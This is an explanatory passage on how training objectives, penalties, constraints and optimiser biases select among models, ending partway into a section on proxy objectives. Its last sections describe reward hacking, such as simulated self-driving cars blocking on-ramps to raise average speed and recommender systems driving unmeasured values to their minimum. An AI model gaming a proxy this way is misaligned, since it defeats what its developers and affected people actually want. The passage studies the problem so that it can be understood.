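A hard constraint restricts the search instead of adding a term to the loss. Requiring w1 = 0 in the two-weight model gives exactly (0, 2), even on the training set where (1, 0) ranks higher. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes penalties and constraints as generally equivalent. For ridge regression and the lasso, minimising the loss plus λ·Ω gives the same result as minimising the loss subject to Ω ≤ C, for a suitable limit C.

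The equivalence can fail for neural networks, whose losses are not convex (bowl-shaped). Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x. This curve is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end, and no value of c gives π/6. If c is below 1, the lowest point is at π/2, where sin x = 1 breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where cos x = 1 is higher than it needs to be.

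Penalties also take work to tune. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues repeated, the aim was a network with half of its parameters set to zero, and it took seven training runs to find a suitable coefficient. They prefer to adjust λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(Ω(w) − C))

Here η is a step size, and λ rises while the model exceeds the limit C and falls when the model is below it. They accept that ordinary penalties suit soft preferences. For firm requirements, they argue that a stated limit is easier to check, whereas lowering a penalty's coefficient relaxes the requirement and can be mistaken for routine tuning. But a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data.

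### Building in knowledge of the task

Smoothness is one of the simplest preferences developers can add to a loss. Suppose a weather station recorded 10 degrees on Monday and 16 on Thursday, but nothing on the days between. Any temperatures for Tuesday and Wednesday fit the record. Penalising the squared difference between consecutive days selects 12 and 14, because equal steps have the smallest sum of squares. The estimate will be wrong if a cold front passed on Wednesday.

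In physics, prior knowledge is often an equation. A physics-informed neural network might take a position and a time and return a temperature. Its loss includes a term that measures how much its outputs violate the known equation at a set of chosen points. *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this term encourages a physically valid solution but does not guarantee one.

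Sometimes developers do not know which features are unreliable, but they do have data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a model into a part Φ that computes features and a final classifier β that combines them. In its practical form, the objective is the average over environments e of

Rₑ(Φ, β) + λ·‖∇Rₑ(Φ, β)‖²

where Rₑ is the loss in environment e and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to β. For the usual losses, the gradient is zero only when no other classifier would do better with those features in that environment. The penalty therefore vanishes only if one classifier is best everywhere. If doctors at one hospital draw ink around suspicious lesions and doctors at another do not, a classifier that uses the ink should fail this test.

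How well IRM works depends on the number of environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and d features have a relation that varies. In the linear case with unlimited data, IRM finds the intended classifier if there are more than d environments, but relies on the varying features if there are d or fewer. The researchers expect complex data such as images to have far more varying features than environments. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the practical form of IRM can do worse in new environments than training without the penalty, even on very simple problems.

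Developers who know which inputs are irrelevant can penalise the model for relying on them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the input gradient wherever an expert has marked the input as irrelevant. This gradient measures how much the output responds to a small change in each input. In the two-weight model, the gradient for x1 is w1, so marking the first sensor as irrelevant adds λ·w1² to the loss. With the original single example, the minimum is exactly (0, 2) for every positive λ. On multiple datasets, Ross and colleagues obtained models that generalised much better when conditions changed between training and testing.

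### Clinicians' expectations in a cancer model

A model is monotonic in an input if its output only ever rises, or only ever falls, as that input increases. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to build doctors' expectations into a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer patient will be alive ten years after treatment. The data covered 85,432 US patients diagnosed in 2004 and 2005, with 23 features for each, and 74.9% of the patients survived the ten years. An ordinary model made of many decision trees sometimes predicted better average survival when the tumour stage was more advanced and all other features were unchanged.

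The researchers asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival. They used the majority answers and further discussion with one clinician to choose nine features, including age, tumour stage and the level of PSA (a blood marker), for which higher values should never raise the predicted chance of survival. They then retrained the model with these expectations as hard constraints. The original and constrained models were both trained on 68,345 patients and tested on the other 17,087. Each had a 0.77 probability of ranking a random survivor above a random patient who died.

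They also drew 300 training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraints improved performance only at 100 and 200 patients. At larger sizes the two versions performed alike, but their predictions for individual patients still differed. This is the expected result of a near-tie, in which the constraints select another member of the near-optimal set without measurably reducing performance. But when the researchers reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could only rise with age and stage, performance was significantly worse at every size.

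Clinicians showed no clear overall preference for the constrained model. Six clinicians each compared charts of the features behind the two models' predictions for 36 patients, and they chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%). They chose it more often when the charts differed more (p = 0.031), which Vallon and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians can tell the models apart. All the test patients came from the same database as the training patients, so it is still unknown whether the constraints would help at other hospitals or in later years.

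### A language model with a fixed list of concepts

Extra terms can also influence how a large model arrives at its outputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Its developers at Guide Labs compiled a list of over 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to mark which ones occur in each passage of the training text. Just before the output, the model expresses its internal state as a sum of three parts: contributions from the listed concepts, those from a larger set of unnamed concepts, and a remainder. Anyone can then calculate how much each part added to the score of each output word.

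The training objective adds three terms to the usual language loss:

L = L_language + λ₁·L_concept + λ₂·L_reconstruction + λ₃·L_independence

The concept term compares the listed concepts with the annotations. The reconstruction term trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the listed ones miss, and the independence term penalises correlation between the two groups. Training also drops the unnamed concepts at random to reduce the model's reliance on them.

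This method keeps the list of concepts available for explaining an output the same across training runs. It appears to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differ in other ways too, so a better test is the developers' comparison of smaller models with and without the concept terms. Across a thousandfold range of computation, the terms reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

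### The limit on learning without labels

Annotating concepts is laborious, and many researchers hoped a penalty alone could lead a model to find meaningful factors. In pictures of cars, for example, the factors might be the type of car and the viewing angle. A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own number, which changes only when that factor does. The usual approach is to train a network to compress each picture into a few numbers and reconstruct the picture from them, with a penalty that pushes the numbers towards statistical independence.

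Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. The normal distribution gives the simplest case. Suppose the true factors z1 and z2 are independent and normal with the same variance, and define

u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2, u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2

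Then u1 and u2 are also independent and normal with that variance. They contain the same information as z1 and z2, so a picture generator that starts from them can produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. But u1 and u2 each mix the two true factors. No one can tell from pictures alone which pair is the real one, and a penalty on dependence is equally low for both. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any independent factors with a probability density, including uniform ones.

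Real pictures may have structure that a model with the right assumptions could exploit, so the researchers also trained over 12,000 models, using six kinds of penalty at six strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. On average, the kind of penalty explained 37% of the variance in how disentangled the models were. Kind and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

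They also found no reliable way to choose λ or recognise a good run without labels for the true factors. When they picked the best settings on one dataset and used them on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59.3% of the time.

### Satisfying a term in an unintended way

A penalty measures a proxy for the property developers want, such as obedience to a physical law or honesty in answers, so a model can lower the penalty without gaining the property. Locatello and colleagues found a clear example. For each picture, their networks produced a mean and a spread for each number in its representation, and training used random samples from that range. Most of the penalties acted on the samples, but researchers normally use the means after training. As the penalty weight λ increased, the samples became less correlated, while the means generally became more correlated.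 The exception was a method that directly penalised correlation between the means.

A wrong solution can also satisfy a loss term based on a physical law. Take the decay equation du/dt = −u with u = 1 at time 0, whose solution is e^(−t). The function u = 0 also satisfies the equation, but not the starting condition. Suppose the loss penalizes errors in the starting value at time 0 and in the equation at times 0.01, 0.02 and so on. A network that outputs 1 at time 0, drops to 0 before time 0.01 and stays there has a loss of zero, but its output at time 1 is 0 instead of about 0.37.

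*Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022) reports what looks like the same failure in practice. In one test case, the equation loss fell steadily but the error remained high, probably because the network had settled on a trivial solution. *ProPINN* (2025) summarises the paper's proposed remedy as gathering more checking points wherever the violation is large, which in the decay example would be inside the sudden drop.

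The penalty that encourages agreement across environments can also fail to rule out unintended solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in the non-linear case, some model has nearly the best possible IRM objective and almost exactly matches the intended classifier on the training environments, yet still relies on the varying features elsewhere. On nearly every input from a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a model trained without the penalty. Its accuracy is close to zero where the correlations reverse.

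A penalty on input gradients can fail to discourage reliance on a feature that determines every output. Suppose a skin lesion model outputs "cancer" whenever the amount of ink passes some threshold, and every training photograph has either plenty of ink or none. A slight change in the ink never crosses the threshold, so the gradient is zero on every photograph. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out, gradients measure the response to tiny changes, while people usually care about the effect of removing a feature.

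Models with named concepts are prone to leakage, in which a concept's activation carries information that its label does not. If activations of 0.91 and 0.97 both count as "sports", the later layers can use the difference to convey something else, such as a person's gender. The developers of Steerling-8B try to limit this by replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones during part of training. Leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), checking that the model predicts the concepts accurately is not enough either.

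*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining the model on shuffled concept labels, so that each training image has the labels of another. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so if the retrained model still classifies images well, its concept activations must be carrying information that the labels never supplied. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage, but an earlier one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final layer could determine the class of an image from the exact values of the activations.

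## What decides between solutions when the loss does not

A training run returns one model even when many fit the data equally well. If no explicit penalty favours one of them, the result depends on the parameters' starting values, how the optimiser updates them, and how the model combines them to make predictions. Researchers call the resulting preference implicit bias.

In the two-weight model we can calculate it exactly. The training loss is (2·w1 + w2 − 2)², and its gradient is

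2·(2·w1 + w2 − 2)·(2, 1)

Every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the training input, (2, 1), to the weights. The multiple changes during training, but the weights never move along (1, −2), the direction in which the loss is flat. The final weights are therefore the starting weights plus c·(2, 1), where c is the value that makes the prediction correct.

Starting from (0, 0), the weights become (2c, c), so 5c = 2 and training ends at (0.8, 0.4). Starting from (0, 1), they become (2c, 1 + c), so 5c + 1 = 2 and training ends at (0.4, 1.2). Gradient descent would reach the intended pair (0, 2) only from a starting point such as (−2, 1).

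The same argument works for any linear model with the squared loss. With the training inputs as the rows of X and the targets as y, the gradient is (2/n)·Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The total movement from start to end is also such a sum, so it is perpendicular to the null space of X. Any other exact solution w′ differs from the final weights only by a vector in that null space. By Pythagoras,

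‖w′ − w_start‖² = ‖w_end − w_start‖² + ‖w′ − w_end‖²

If an exact fit exists and the step size is small enough, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest its starting point. If it starts at zero, that is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which ridge regression also selects when λ is tiny. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits this theorem to Engl and colleagues (1996).

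A different optimiser can reach a different solution from the same starting point. Adam, which is widely used for neural networks, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Here the gradient for w1 is always twice the gradient for w2, so dividing cancels this difference and both weights move by the same amount. If Adam starts from (0, 0) and converges, it ends at (2/3, 2/3).

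### Writing the weights as squares

The parameterisation matters too. Suppose a program stores two numbers u1 and u2 and uses w1 = u1² and w2 = u2² as its weights. It can still represent every solution with non-negative weights. Let r = 2 − 2·w1 − w2 be the amount by which the prediction falls short. If gradient descent takes very small steps in u1 and u2, the chain rule gives

dw1/dt = 16·r·w1

dw2/dt = 8·r·w2

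Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, and the relative growth rate of w1 is always double that of w2. If both start at a small value ε, then w1/ε = (w2/ε)² throughout training, which means w2² = ε·w1. For ε = 0.0001, training ends at about (0.995, 0.01). As ε shrinks to zero, the result approaches (1, 0), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which the lasso selects.

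With more weights and examples, each log(wᵢ/ε) ends up as a weighted sum of the training inputs' i-th entries. That is the condition for minimising

Σ [wᵢ·log(wᵢ/ε) − wᵢ]

among the exact fits. When ε is tiny, this sum is roughly log(1/ε)·Σwᵢ, so minimising it means minimising the sum of the weights. Models that need negative weights can use a difference of two squares and get the same result for absolute values. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, classes this process as an entropy mirror flow.

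| Training method | Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction when the first sensor fails (right answer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Gradient descent | (0, 1) | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.2 |
| Adam | (0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| Gradient descent on squared weights | (0.0001, 0.0001) | (0.995, 0.01) | 0.01 |

All four runs bring the training loss to zero.

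### Classifiers and ReLU networks

The usual loss for classifiers never reaches zero. If each example has a label of +1 or −1, and its margin m is the label times the model's output, then the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is positive for every finite margin. Once a linear model classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training and only their direction converges.

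When the weights are large, an example with margin m contributes about e^(−m) to the loss, so the examples with the smallest margin dominate. Lai and colleagues credit two 2018 papers, one by Soudry and colleagues and one by Ji and Telgarsky, with proving that the direction of the weights then converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin for weights of a given length. The starting point does not affect this final direction, although convergence is very slow.

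Suppose the readings (2, 1) mean "on" and (−2, −1) mean "off". The maximum-margin direction is then (2, 1), so the classifier gives the unreliable first sensor twice the weight of the second. If the first sensor fails and reads −1 while the second correctly reads 1, the output is 2·(−1) + 1 = −1, and the classifier wrongly predicts "off".

These proofs are for linear models. A ReLU unit, the standard building block of many neural networks, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. An example that produces a zero contributes nothing to the unit's gradient, so which examples shape the weights can change during training. Lai and colleagues set out what theorists know about networks of such units with the squared loss:

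- If the training inputs are exactly perpendicular to one another, gradient descent still ends at the fit nearest the start.
- For arbitrary data there is no such rule even for a single unit. The known guarantee is only that the weights move at most twice as far as the nearest fit would require.
- For random inputs with very many features, which are almost perpendicular, Lai and colleagues prove that training ends close to the nearest fit but not exactly at it. With n examples and d independent features of equal variance, the gap is proportional to √(n/d).

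The third result covers networks with one or two units and requires d to be larger than n². For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, that would mean more than 2.5 billion features per image, but each image has only 3,072. Other theorems cover very wide networks, but Zhao notes that such a theorem may explain why training converges without explaining how a network learns features. For the networks people use in practice, the evidence about implicit bias is mostly experimental.

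### The random-label experiment

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. Inception, a standard image classifier, still learned every label. On test images it did no better than chance, about 10%, because the random labels had no relation to the images. When they trained the same network on the true labels, without any explicit regulariser, it got about 86% of the test images right.

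This was puzzling because the usual explanation for good performance on new data was that a model is not flexible enough to memorise its training set. A network that can memorise random labels can also fit the true labels and still fail on almost everything else. Such a network is easy to make by adding the test images to the training set with wrong labels and training until the network fits everything. It would score perfectly on the original training images and terribly on the test images.

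Regularisers do not explain the difference either. Adding weight decay (a ridge penalty) and randomly cropped copies of the images raised test accuracy only to about 89%. Something in the network's design or in the search must usually lead to a good solution.

### Simple functions and simple mistakes

A popular explanation is that neural networks favour simple functions, and that real labels, unlike random ones, often have a simple relation to the images. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^128 possible functions from these inputs to the output. If random weights produced them all equally often, even billions of draws would almost never give the same function twice. Instead, a few very simple functions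 came up again and again. These networks were untrained, so the bias comes from the architecture and the way its weights are drawn, not from gradient descent. Arguments that count possible solutions as if they were equally likely can therefore be badly wrong.

Gradient descent also favours some solutions because it learns some patterns much sooner than others. For example, only the intended weights (0, 2) exactly fit the two nearly identical inputs (2, 1) and (2, 1.01) with targets 2 and 2.02. From (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights reach about (0.80, 0.41) after 1,000 steps, with an average loss below 0.0001. Getting halfway from there to (0, 2) takes about 174,000 steps. Most people would have stopped training long before then, so the implicit bias decides between solutions with nearly equal losses as well as those with exactly equal losses. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019)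 found in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that neural networks similarly fit slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones.

A bias towards simplicity is harmful when the simplest rule that fits the training data is the wrong one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that showed either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images and left the vehicles alone, accuracy fell to about chance, so the networks had relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle almost completely.

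The surgical ink around skin lesions is probably an example of this. Purple marks are easier to detect than the irregularities a dermatologist looks for, so if using either reduced the loss equally, the model would probably learn to use the ink.

### Same error, different forecasts

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) studied how much the optimiser matters when the error stays about the same. They trained four types of network to forecast the next day's volatility (the size of price movements) of S&P 500 stocks, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and the newer Muon. They ran each of the twelve combinations of network and optimiser 13 times, with a test set of 564,795 observations.

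The average errors of all twelve lay between 0.575 and 0.591 on a normalised scale. The researchers could not detect a difference in 59 of the 66 pairwise comparisons, but this does not show that the errors are equal. When they tested for equality within 0.005, only 31 pairs passed.

To separate the optimiser's effect from that of the random seed, they then gave the optimisers identical starting weights and data order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, all except Adam against Muon on a transformer, the two optimisers' forecasts differed 1.3 to 7.8 times more than forecasts from repeated runs of either one. The forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of a typical forecast error, while the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of a typical error.

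The networks had learned to use different parts of the past. In one type of network, training with Adam led to more reliance on the most recent days, while training with Muon led to more reliance on an earlier period. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to build portfolios, risk-adjusted returns before costs were similar, but the amount of trading varied by up to 58%, which would matter to an investor who pays for each trade.

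The optimiser's update rule alone may not have caused all of these differences. The researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination, and weight decay is an explicit penalty. A simple linear model also had a lower error than any of the networks, so none of these differences produced a better forecast than the linear model's.

### Starting from a pretrained model

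Most developers of language models now pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it from those weights on a much smaller set of examples. The nearest-fit theorem suggests why the starting point matters more in fine-tuning. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data constrain, and with few examples and billions of weights, almost all directions stay unchanged. Those directions contain most of what a pretrained model has learned, whereas in a randomly initialised model they contain noise.

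Suppose earlier training gave the two-weight model weights of (0, 1.9), so that its predictions depend on the second sensor. Gradient descent on the single example (2, 1) then ends at (0.04, 1.92), which predicts 1.92 when the first sensor fails. If earlier training instead gave weights of (0.9, 0), the same example leads to (0.98, 0.04), which predicts 0.04 in that case.

Two starting points with the same score can respond very differently to the same further training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints, saved at different points in the training of the language model OLMo-2, that each solved 3.5% of a set of artificial arithmetic problems. They then trained both in the same way, with rewards for correct answers. The best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

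### Reinforcement learning and the nearest solution

Fine-tuning methods can also differ in where the training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates its own answers and a program checks each one. Training on a model's own current answers is called on-policy.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training favours solutions close to the original model. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions over answers:

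KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y)·log(q(y)/p(y))

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and that B and C are both correct. Any mixture of B and C earns full reward. The mixture with the smallest KL divergence from the original model keeps their ratio, giving B 0.75 and C 0.25. Its divergence is log(1/0.4) = 0.92. A model trained to fit a supervised dataset in which every answer is C would have a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

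Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 or 1 converges to the rewarded solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model. Their proof is for an idealised procedure that alternates between discarding the wrong answers and fitting the model fully to the rest. Ordinary gradient descent does not follow this procedure exactly. If it adjusts one score per answer in small steps, B has a probability of about 95% and C about 4% by the time the correct answers total 99%. This result is much closer to the original model than always answering C, but it is not the closest solution.

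The researchers used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method and added no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning hardly changed performance on older, unrelated tasks as the models learned the new one. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but caused much more forgetting.

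The researchers investigated the cause by training a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4, "2" was as good as "4". They then measured how much the network forgot of its earlier training in classifying clothes. The KL divergence between the original and retrained networks on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original network's own answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from the answers it trained towards, which supervised training can imitate.

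In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in forgetting in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, and identified on-policy data as the main reason. Models forgot much less during supervised fine-tuning when they wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Using only answers from the original model was not enough to get this result.

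Later work disputes parts of the explanation. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses a method in which a model trains on its own answers but imitates a version of itself that has seen extra information. The paper proves that this target is generally further from the original model than necessary, so on-policy data alone does not guarantee the nearest solution. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier abilities than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used another measure of drift and found that two models with nearly identical drift retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.

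Some of the forgetting may also come from learning rates that are too high. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning with smaller learning rates can preserve general abilities while learning the new task about equally well. Earlier, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that a smaller rate reduced forgetting but led to worse performance on the new task. There is good evidence that on-policy training often changes a model less, but weaker evidence that KL divergence explains why it forgets less.

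Staying close to the pretrained model is not always good, because the nearest solution keeps any unwanted behaviour that doesn't affect the reward.

### Gains from random rewards

If the starting model contributes so much, a reward that contains no information about the task might still improve the model's score. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark.

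| Reward given to an answer | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 if correct | 29.1 |
| 1 if it matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| 1 or 0 at random | 21.4 |
| 1 if it puts an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But the same rewards usually brought little improvement in Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

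Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code while solving problems, even though it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 95%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

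It is less obvious why random rewards should strengthen a habit, since they reward and punish it equally often. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can usefully raise a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. They argue that this limit favours whatever the model already does often. When they removed clipping, the results varied by chance from run to run.

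Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached a different conclusion about clipping. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and performance often improved without it. Random rewards also improved a strong Llama-based model in their experiments. Their explanation is that a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

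Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. Llama3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, Qwen's rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards improved its performance steadily. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. On a 2025 competition whose questions were newer than the models' training data, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

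Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside a model. After training with spurious rewards, the model predicted the answers to contaminated problems better but the text of those problems worse. By copying internal activity from the trained model into the original one, and by strengthening or weakening particular units, they traced the effect to a group of middle layers that trigger recall of stored answers.

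Memorisation cannot explain everything, however. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on artificial problems, using the same written answers and the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, and the other had some further training on more specialised text. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. With answers written by the later checkpoint, it rose by 2.9 points for the earlier checkpoint and 13.7 for the later one. The difference between the checkpoints must therefore come from their starting weights. This also counts against the explanation by Chen, Li and colleagues, which depends on how many of the answers are right.

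In one condition, the best of 16 runs raised the later checkpoint's score from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain across the 16 was 4.5 points. With a random reward, nobody can tell in advance which run will do well, and picking it out afterwards requires the correct answers.

Given these results, a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that a reward taught the intended skill. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several model families. In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, they also recommend using spurious rewards as a control. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than the control did.

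## When the objective is a proxy for what is wanted

In the two-weight model, one extra training example was enough to rank the unwanted weights (1, 0) above the intended (0, 2). Such wrong rankings are common in practice because developers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they have to train on a proxy objective, as Amazon did when it trained on its hiring record.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The aim is to keep everyone's total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when a policy (a rule for choosing actions) was trained to maximise average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway then moved freely, while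 the cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy objective in a way that does not serve what the developers wanted. It results from a fault in the reward, though a system can also learn an unintended goal from a correct reward. The problem is much older than machine learning. Goodhart's law, often quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

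### How optimisation enlarges a small error

A proxy can be almost perfect on average and still fail badly once something optimises it. Suppose a chatbot can give 1,000 different answers to a question, all equally likely. For 999 of them, the proxy score equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last answer is worthless, but a scoring fault gives it 5. The average error is 0.005. The chatbot then draws n answers at random and shows the user the one with the highest score.

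| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of showing the worthless answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

A little selection helps, because most high proxy scores reflect real quality. With more selection, the search almost always picks the one option whose high score does not. The average proxy score increases with each row of the table, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

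*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that optimising an imperfect proxy often produces this rise and fall, across a wide range of environments and reward functions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study in which researchers deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In some cases the true reward collapsed suddenly after both rewards had improved for a long time.

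### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse proxies that mention only some of the things people value. In their main example, a service recommends content to its users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The last is extremely hard to measure, so the designers give the system (the "robot") a proxy that contains only revenue and engagement. The model makes four assumptions:

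- People always prefer more of each attribute, and the proxy always rises with the attributes it mentions.
- Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot changes the world gradually and continues until the proxy is as high as it can be.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state would not be final.

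In the example, the total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below 0, and the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The total is 16. As the robot shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still grow, so the robot continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

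The loss of value can also be unlimited. Suppose two units of resources are available for two attributes, and each attribute is worth the logarithm of its share. An even split has a total value of 0. If the proxy includes only the first attribute, the robot might move to a split of 1.9 and 0.1, worth −1.7, and then to 1.999 and 0.001, worth −6.2. The second move raises the proxy by only 0.05. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any incomplete proxy eventually causes an arbitrarily large loss if moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted attribute can fall low enough to cause such a loss.

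These results depend on attributes competing for resources and on the robot never stopping early. If better content raised both revenue and well-being, omitting well-being would do less harm. In the recommendation example, a robot that stopped halfway would have done a perfect job.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted attributes, which works in the model but requires some way to protect things that nobody has listed. The other is to revise the proxy regularly so that it contains whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resources. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement add seven times as much as diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to ask for them. When all four reach 5, they add equal amounts, and the designers should switch the robot off. This second remedy works only if the robot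 wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

### When a proxy is completely safe

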